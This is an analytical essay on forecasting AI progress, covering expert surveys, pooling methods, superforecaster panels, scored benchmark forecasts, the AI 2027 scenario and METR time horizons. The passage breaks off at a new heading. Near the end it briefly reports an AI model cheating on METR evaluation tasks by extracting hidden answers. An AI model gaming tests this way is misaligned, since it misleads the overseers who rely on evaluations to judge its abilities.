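Some respondents instead get a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which asks when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 round, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. In the latest round, Portfolio gives 2042 and 2098. Both times, the wait for FAOL was about four times as long as the wait for HLMI, even though FAOL should come no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

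The two sets of questions differ in assumptions and order as well as definition. Only the HLMI questions tell respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, and the FAOL question comes after a series of questions about particular jobs. A respondent who has just thought about surgeons may find it easier to imagine an occupation that resists automation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi suggested that people may expect humans to bar machines from at least one job, or expect someone to keep working. Such respondents would be confusing feasibility with adoption, which the survey team also suspected, but the team does not know what accounts for the gap between the answers.

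Adamczewski treats the HLMI and FAOL questions as two wordings for the same event and pools them into one forecast. He argues that readers will remember a single headline number anyway, and that leaving the choice to them has favoured the earlier date. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, 7 reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

The objection to pooling the two sets of answers is that if both questions describe the same event, a fourfold gap means at least one set is badly wrong. Pooling gives a date in between and hides the best evidence of how unstable the answers are. AI Impacts still reports them separately.

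### Fitting a curve to three answers

Each respondent gives three points, but an analyst needs a whole curve to combine answers from people who were asked different questions. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, which, like the lognormal, covers only positive times and has a long late tail. Two numbers determine its shape, so it can match any two of the points but usually not all three.

A gamma curve often comes close to the survey answers. The median answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with a median of 20 years can put its 10% point at 4.9 years and its 90% point at 52.8 years.

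It gives poor fits for respondents who think a very long wait is possible. Suppose a respondent gives 10 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 150 years for 90%. The table compares two gamma curves with these answers. AI Impacts used squared error to choose the best fit. Adamczewski recommends log loss as an alternative, and the table shows it as the excess over a perfect fit.

| | By 10 years | By 20 years | By 150 years | Squared error | Excess log loss |
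|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | | |
| Narrow curve | 10% | 50% | over 99.99% | 0.010 | 1.83 |
| Wide curve | 18% | 33% | 95% | 0.038 | 0.11 |

The narrow curve has the lower squared error. It matches two of her answers exactly, and moving the third from 90% to almost 100% adds only 0.1², or 0.01. But she gave a 10% chance of waiting more than 150 years, and the narrow curve gives less than one in a billion. Log loss compares probabilities near 0 and 1 by their ratios, so it penalises this difference heavily and favours the wide curve.

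The real data contain similar cases. One respondent gave a 90% chance of reaching a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When a curve fit one of the answers badly, it was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point.

He replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three answers. They are part of a commercial product of his, but he has published the fitted curves. The combined forecast barely changed, and he does not fully understand why. Part of the reason is that a large error in one person's forecast can have little effect on the average of a thousand. For example, changing 90% to 100% for 15% of the respondents raises the average probability at that date by only 1.5 percentage points.

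Beyond the longest horizon a survey asks about, an individual's forecast comes entirely from the shape of the curve fitted to their answers. The half of the sample given fixed years was asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. A gamma curve through the last two points has a median of about 160 years, and a lognormal through the same points has a median of about 230.

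### Where the width of a pooled forecast comes from

A pooled forecast can be wide because each person is unsure or because people disagree. Take the expert in the running example, with a median of 8 years, a 90% range of 5 to 12.8 and a log spread of 0.286. A colleague is just as sure of himself but has a median of 32 years and a range of 20 to 51. Averaging their probabilities at every date gives a forecast whose log variance is the average of their own variances plus the variance of their medians:

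0.286² + (½ ln 4)² = 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56

The square root of the pooled variance is a log spread of 0.75, and 85% of that variance comes from disagreement between the experts. Two other experts who agree, both giving a median of 16 years and a log spread of 0.75, produce a pooled forecast with the same centre and log spread.

The forecasts are still quite different. The pair who agree give a 27% chance of completion between 12 and 20 years from now, but the pair who disagree give only 6%, because that period is late for one of them and early for the other. The pair who agree also have no dispute for a planner to investigate, whereas finding out which of the two confident experts who disagree has the better argument could narrow the range to 5–12.8 or 20–51 years.

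The raw HLMI answers give a rough breakdown of the real survey's width into personal uncertainty, disagreement between people and the effect of wording. Among researchers who gave dates, the median answers for 10%, 50% and 90% correspond to a personal log spread of about 0.90. Their dates for the 50% point ran from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 at the 85th, a log spread of about 0.95 between people. The two wordings, with medians of 20 and 40 years, add a log spread of about 0.35. The square root of the sum of the three squared spreads is 1.35, close to the 1.4 or so implied by the published HLMI curve, which reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. On these figures, disagreement contributes about half of the variance, personal uncertainty somewhat less, and wording around 7%. The breakdown is approximate because the median answers to three questions need not describe any one respondent.

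The published plots make it easy to miss how much researchers disagree. They show a 95% band around the average curve, which indicates how far the average might move with a different sample of researchers, and a large sample makes that band narrow. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot. He instead shades the middle half of the curves, where the chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048 ranges from 1% to 60%.

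### Averages and medians

AI Impacts pools responses by averaging respondents' probabilities at each date. Averaging their dates would be misleading, because a few people give extremely distant ones. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 1,310 and the median was 20.

Adamczewski takes the median probability at each date. With an odd number of rising curves, this gives the same result as taking the median date at each probability, since both depend only on whether most of the curves have reached a given probability by a given date.

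Suppose a third expert joins the two who disagreed, with a median of 16 years and the same log spread of 0.286. His probability lies between theirs at every date, so the median of the three curves is his own curve, with a 90% range of 10 to 26 years. Averaging the three curves gives a wider range, about 6 to 43 years, because each outer expert's curve gets a third of the weight. The median curve would be just as narrow if the outer experts had given medians of 2 and 128 years.

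The survey answers show the same pattern. The median respondent gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, but the mean was 6% because a minority thought it quite possible. By 2500, FAOL is nearly certain on most of the fitted curves, but a minority of sceptics pulls the mean well below the median. The mean curve therefore starts higher and finishes lower than the median curve, which makes it wider.

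A third method averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to extreme forecasts. If two experts give 1% and 10%, their plain average is 5.5% and their log-odds average is 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the plain average falls only to 5.05%, but the log-odds average falls to 1.0%. Giving her forecast this much influence is sensible if she has good reason to be so sure, but harmful if she is overprecise. Adamczewski could not use this method on the raw answers, because a single answer of 0% or 100% can determine the result for everyone. When he capped the extreme answers to make it work, he found that plain averaging gave results similar to a version that treats anything below 10% as 10% and anything above 90% as 90%.

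His preferred forecast uses a different definition and different pooling from the published ones. The table compares them. The log spreads come from the 20% and 80% years, counted from 2023.

| Event | Pooling | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year | Log spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 1.4 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 2.0 |
| Both, interpolated | Mean | 2036 | 2071 | about 2290 | 1.8 |
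| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 0.7 |

His table gives 2110 for the 50% year of FAOL, although his text and the published survey give 2116. The third row is an estimate of what averaging would have produced if only the definition had changed. It comes from interpolating between the published points on the first two curves and giving the two curves equal weight. Its last date is very rough because the HLMI curve has to be extended past 2110.

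The last two rows differ only in how the forecasts are pooled. The 50% year is nearly the same in both, so combining HLMI with FAOL accounts for almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073. Taking medians makes the 20% year 12 years later and the 80% year nearly two centuries earlier. This narrower range comes from the choice of median, so someone who compared only the first and last rows could wrongly conclude that researchers are more certain than earlier reports implied.

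Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it for convenience. He recommends reporting the 20% and 80% years instead of a single date, which helps readers see that the forecast is a distribution. But that range spans either 55 years or more than 250, depending on a choice he considers close to arbitrary.

### When averaging corrects overprecision

If people's ranges are too narrow, a method that widens the combined forecast looks like a remedy. Cooke's panels offer some support for this, since the simple average of the experts' distributions was well calibrated on held-out questions even though most individual experts were not.

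Averaging experts' distributions widens the pooled forecast by adding the disagreement between experts, but that disagreement reflects only part of their error. Each expert's median is wrong partly for individual reasons, such as an unusual view of one research method, and partly for reasons shared across the field. The individual errors make experts disagree but largely cancel when many experts are pooled. The shared error remains in the centre of the pooled forecast, and its size can't be estimated from how much the experts disagree.

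Suppose there are many experts like the first two, each with a log spread of 0.286, and their medians differ by a log spread of 0.69. Averaging their distributions gives a pooled log spread of 0.75. If the experts share no error, the correct log spread is only 0.286, and the pooled 90% range will contain nearly every outcome. If their shared error has a log spread of 0.6, the correct log spread is 0.66, and the pooled range covers about 94% of outcomes, close to the intended 90%. If the shared error is 1.2, coverage falls to 68%. The experts' answers are identical in all three cases. Averaging therefore offsets overprecision when the disagreement is about as large as the shared error, as it seems to have been in Cooke's panels, whose questions were soon resolved.

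The wording effect suggests that the shared error in forecasts of human-level AI may be large. If AI Impacts had asked everyone for dates, the disagreement among the answers would not have shown that another wording doubles the forecast wait. If the survey had asked only about tasks, the fourfold gap between HLMI and FAOL would also have stayed hidden. These shifts affect everyone who reads the same question, and there may be others caused by features of the questions that no survey has varied.

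An analyst who uses the median curve should therefore add a separate allowance for shared error, because that curve contains hardly any of the disagreement and none of the shared error. Applying a full widening factor from quiz experiments to the average curve would count some uncertainty twice, because those factors measure the whole error of individual ranges, including the personal part.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

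The Forecasting Research Institute asks smaller groups about similar events and compares AI experts with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate on shorter-range questions. In its 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2060, with a range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they predate much of the recent progress in AI.

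The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a newer panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, meaning that most panelists agree it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If we treat the two medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50% of 80%, or 40%. The unconditional forecast reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which is some time after 2050. Comparing 2050 with the AI Impacts survey's 2042 means comparing forecasts with different definitions, conditions and respondents.

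In 2022, superforecasters gave a date 14 years later than experts did, but in 2026 their date was 3 years earlier. Superforecasters in the newer panel also gave an earlier date for a nearer milestone, when AI will complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. Their median was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. The questions and the people changed between the two surveys, so the reversal is only weak evidence that superforecasters changed their minds more than experts did.

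Asking whether panelists will agree lets the institute score a forecast of something as hard to define as AGI, but it also makes the answers easy to misreport. Another question for the panel described several scenarios for 2030, including one of rapid progress, and asked what share of panelists would choose each as the closest match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as though it were the probability of that scenario.

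An answer of 23% can reflect very different beliefs about 2030. One expert might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid. Another might be certain of a mixed outcome that 23% of panelists will call rapid, and so see no chance of a majority choosing that scenario. Readers raised this problem in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel. The institute changed both the report and the post, which now describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. A forum writer called titotal, who seems to have helped bring about the change, later published a full account of the error.

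## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress have come due, such as when AI would write a school essay, win a mathematics medal or reach a given score on a test, though it is too early to score forecasts of human-level AI. Since 2022, AI researchers and superforecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. People who follow AI closely forecast test scores more accurately, and some of those who published forecasts of the fastest progress gave dates that were too early.

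### Old predictions and the survey milestones

The oldest predictions also gave dates that were too early. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when a machine would match human thinking, from a database going back to the 1950s. Experts contradicted each other, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often predicted 15 to 25 years. A prediction of 20 years made in 1960 already has a stretch factor (actual time divided by predicted time) of at least 3.3.

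The AI Impacts survey provides a more useful record because it also covers 32 narrow milestones. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 answers with events and counted six median dates that were too early and six that were too late. This even split is misleading because all six late dates were 2026, and in 2023 a forecast of 2026 could be scored only if the milestone had arrived early. Nine other milestones with the same median date could not yet be scored.

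The direction of the error also varied by type of task. AI wrote simple Python programs and answered open-ended factual questions four or five years before the median date. It missed the median date for folding laundry and for playing the video games Angry Birds and StarCraft. Alexander calls the grading hard and subjective, and his tables are inconsistent about whether AI had reached two of the milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video.

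The researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had happened, eight of them before the date by which respondents gave them only a 10% chance of happening. If the 32 forecasts were calibrated, only about three milestones should ever arrive that early. All nine also happened before their median dates, but that was inevitable because no median date in the 2022 survey was earlier than 2024.

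But those eight were not separate surprises. Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the survey went out, including a poker milestone that AI reached in 2019. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey ended, when the median forecasts for them had been 4 to 10 years.

Alexander suspects that researchers forecast a wait that sounds reasonable, regardless of the year in which they are asked. If people always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, their forecasts look excellent when the task happens to take six years and terrible when it is about to be solved. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical median date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had kept forecasting the same wait, and not at all if they had kept forecasting the same date.

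The largest errors concern mathematics. The 2016 respondents gave a median date of 2066 for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and the 2022 respondents gave 2037. Benjamin Todd, a writer on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reviewed recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and reported that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. If this meets the milestone, AI reached it in 10 years instead of the 50 forecast in 2016, and in 4 years instead of the 15 forecast in 2022. The stretch factors are 0.2 and 0.27.

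AI Impacts asked in December 2024 when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. He had forecast a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a direct comparison of AI experts with superforecasters. Several questions concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to compare AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest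 existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If a single surprise could produce all of them, the chance could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The evidence that both groups were too pessimistic is therefore strong only if the outcomes were fairly independent. Either way, the superforecasters did worse than the experts on every question.

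The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year, but they captured 0.01 million.

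Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than the extrapolation.

The institute's newer panel has continued to underestimate test scores. At the end of 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute's report on that survey, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed.

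The set contained only 15 hard problems, though, so 33% means five solved. A reader of the report pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems, which makes GPT-5.2's lead smaller than it looks from the scores. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems. The experts' forecasts were too low in either case, but the size of the error is uncertain because there were so few problems.

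In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes four times out of five. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

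That already exceeds the public's median and covers most of the rise that the other groups had expected over eight months. The question is about the longest horizon reached by the end of the year, so the answer cannot fall. Todd had forecast 6 hours and judged in October that his forecast was on track.

Revenue forecasts were too low as well. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

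### People who follow AI closely

A group that expected much faster AI progress forecast it more accurately. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most found the survey through an AI newsletter and its publisher's posts on X, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results. Respondents could also give 80% ranges, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

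| Question | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
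| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right on average, with one clearly too high and two too low. Forecasters also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, a 65% chance for AI acting on its own, and a 30% chance for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three.

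Forecasters underestimated revenue the most. Part of the $4.7 billion starting figure was four months old, and Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Starting from that figure, a forecast that revenue would triple would still have been too low, at $19.2 billion, because revenue grew nearly fivefold. But forecasters overestimated the rise in public concern, which hardly increased.

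One way to convert an error in a forecast score into an error in a date is to measure progress by the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. On this scale, rising from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as rising from 10% to 20%. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he did not allow for this.

By this measure, the actual gain was 0.5 times the forecast gain on SWE-bench Verified, 1.0 on FrontierMath, 1.4 on OSWorld and 1.9 on Cybench. On RE-Bench, whose score is not a percentage, the ratio was 1.1. At a steady rate of progress, AI would have taken two years to make the gain forecast for one year on SWE-bench Verified, but only about six months on Cybench. The median ratio is 1.1, so the forecasts were well centred, but the log spread of the five ratios is about 0.5. This spread is a rough estimate of the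 timing error that remains in one-year forecasts even when the group has no clear bias.

Other forecasters provide less to measure. The State of AI Report, an annual review, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, usually for the following year, and graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Like the results for Kahn and Wiener's list, these grades do not show how early the correct predictions came true. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four still undecided.

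Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly so. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months, a stretch factor of 1 to 3. Like the people most prone to optimism in the experiments, they were forecasting their own work in public.

### A scenario that events first trailed and then caught up with

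*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI might take over its own development during 2027. It included many figures so that readers could check the scenario later. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published the first check, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimates that the measured quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. Progress predicted to take eight months therefore took a year, a stretch factor of about 1.5.

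The scenario's errors varied by quantity. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted in the scenario. The company's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure of 65% is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The AI Futures Project prefers the 65% figure because it considers the computing power predictions less central to the pace of progress. The result for METR's time horizon also depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original forecasting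 model, but at 66% of the pace of a curve that the group had published with an error in it.

The pace could be below 100% even if Kokotajlo and his colleagues were not optimistic in the sense used here. According to a note added to the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year, and their medians were later. In a lognormal forecast with a log spread of 0.665, the mode is 64% of the median, so if the median proves exactly right, events will run at only 64% of the pace of the most likely scenario.

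In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and estimated that progress was at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The rise from 65% is hard to interpret because they had removed some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, which the 2025 survey had overestimated. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. Revenue was now far ahead of the scenario's predictions. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

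METR then published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its own models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the main estimate was that scores on a set of internal tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later.

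Even forecasters who predicted early dates had not expected this acceleration. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given this kind of acceleration about a 4% chance. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company removed the most important data from the published report as commercially sensitive. METR's estimate also describes the current speed of progress on well-specified tests, whereas the earlier gradings compared how far various quantities had moved since April 2025. Progress can be faster than a scenario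 predicted while still being behind it. An analyst who took a stretch factor from this scenario would have used 1.5 in February and might have used less than 1 in November.

### Ranges that were too narrow before anything happened

An analyst can sometimes detect overprecision before outcomes are known. Late in 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was about the share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest, and readers could give a range as wide as 0 to 100%. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that no possible answer lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at most half of the readers could be right. He reports the same overconfidence on every question.

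The calculation uses only the ranges. For each possible outcome, the analyst counts how many ranges contain it. The highest count, divided by the number of ranges, is the best coverage the group can achieve. The expert in the running example gave 5 to 12.8 years, and the colleague who disagreed with her gave 20 to 51. These ranges do not overlap, so the pair's coverage cannot exceed half. Adding a third expert's range of 10 to 26 years, which overlaps with both, raises the limit to two-thirds.

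Under the earlier assumptions, 90% ranges with only 50% coverage would need to be 2.4 times as wide, so Carlini's readers needed to widen theirs by at least that factor. But a group can pass this test with bad ranges. If everyone had given the same narrow range, the limit on coverage would have been 100%, and the error would have appeared only if the outcome fell outside that range.

The ranges in the 2025 survey look much better. Across its seven questions, 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the outcome, against an intended 80%. Widening the ranges by only about 6% would correct this. But the survey's forecasts were for one year ahead, while Carlini's were for at least two. Also, only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

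The 906 ranges also concern only seven outcomes. When the group's median happens to be close to the actual outcome, as it was on RE-Bench, even fairly narrow ranges contain that outcome. On revenue, where the median was off by nearly half, coverage fell to 58%, and the ranges would have needed to be 1.6 times as wide. Todd's own forecasts had a similar result. Three of five outcomes fell within his ranges, and on the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

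### How much the scores can reveal

These records provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in its survey, perhaps because a single underlying ability drives them all. If the forecast errors on five benchmarks had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much information about the average error as 1.7 independent questions. The errors in 2025 went in both directions, so their correlation may have been lower, but the ChatGPT milestones all arrived together.

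Errors can also accumulate within a single forecast. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader quotes Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's model for forecasting advanced AI. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by 30% a year. The actual figure was 200%, which is about four times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Her smaller errors went in the same direction and added to this one.

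The choice of benchmarks also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Survey writers have no reason to ask about tests that AI has already solved, and they tend to pick ones on which companies compete. The best score so far cannot fall, so someone who underestimates the companies' effort will always predict too low a score. Tasks that few laboratories care about may take much longer. Researchers in both 2016 and 2022 expected Angry Birds to be among the first milestones AI would reach, but AI had still not reached it when Alexander wrote. Their predicted order for the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

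Benchmarks, and who runs them, can also change between the forecast and the outcome. The maintainers of OSWorld revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the year's result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The starting figure for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's tests and the final one from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores.

A more serious problem is that AI may score highly on a benchmark without being able to do the corresponding work. RE-Bench is meant to measure how well AI can do AI research, but its tasks are short and clean and provide quick feedback, unlike a real project with millions of lines of code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in real research than on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of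 task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, so the two accounts may cover different companies as well as use different measures. Other signs of practical use do not all support his account. Customers paid far more for AI than forecasters expected, and according to Todd it assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most of the panel had expected 4%. However, AI has had no large effects on employment or economic growth, and neither Todd nor most other forecasters expected any by now.

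### From benchmark errors to dates for human-level AI

Benchmark forecasts test only how fast someone expects AI to improve. A date for human-level AI also depends on how much improvement is required, so the record of underestimates does not by itself justify moving that date earlier.

Suppose the expert in the running example thinks her technology needs 8 units of progress and expects one unit a year. If scored forecasts show that progress is 1.5 times as fast as she assumed, her median falls from 8 years to 5.3. But she might also learn that high benchmark scores come with less practical ability than she had thought, and raise the requirement to 12 units, which returns her median to 8 years. A year in which AI beats every benchmark forecast without taking over much work could justify both changes.

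Experts disagree about what human-level AI requires more than their forecasting scores would suggest. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree mainly about how to interpret benchmarks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The later group's average was slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would "naively" put human-level AI on track for that year. But people who expected it later could make the same argument for their own dates.

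Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the questions that resolved first. Those were forecasts of risks, not dates, but the result is a further reason to doubt that short-range scores can identify the best long-range forecasters.

Forecasters also learn from their errors. AI Impacts' respondents forecast half as long a wait for machines that can do every task at the end of 2024 as in 2022, and Lifland moved his median for an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's study. Adjusting these new forecasts by the errors of old ones would correct for surprises that the forecasters have already taken into account. Forecasters may even have overreacted. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median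 forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered the 2025 survey before that, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

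## Setting the width for an AI milestone with few precedents

An analyst who wants to widen forecasts of human-level AI has no scored forecasts to calculate the widening factor from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, lists this among the field's main weaknesses. The analyst therefore has to estimate the width from a mix of measured and guessed quantities. A nearer and better-defined milestone shows how this can work.

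### A month of work, half the time

A planner might want to know when an AI model will complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. METR's 50% time horizon measures progress towards this milestone. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff estimate how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, fit a curve of the AI's success rate against that time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

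METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). How long that takes depends on which part of METR's record the analyst uses to estimate the doubling time.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Wait | Date, counted from mid-March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 300 days | January 2027 |
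| 2023 | 131 days | 440 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 665 days | January 2028 |

The starting point is also uncertain, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The wait would be about 140 days from 55 hours on the fastest trend and about 845 days from 8.5 hours on the slowest, but each figure assumes that both errors are at their extremes. If the errors are independent, their log variances add. Treating the waits of 300 and 665 days as the ends of a 90% range gives a log spread of 0.24, and treating the interval for the starting point as a 95% interval gives 0.25. The combined log spread is then 0.35, which gives a 90% range of 250 to 780 days.

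These inputs are less reliable than they look. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. It calculated the three doubling times in January, before correcting a mistake in March that had affected its measurements. The interval also doesn't account for some choices about scoring. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting a task's hidden answers.

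### If the trend changes

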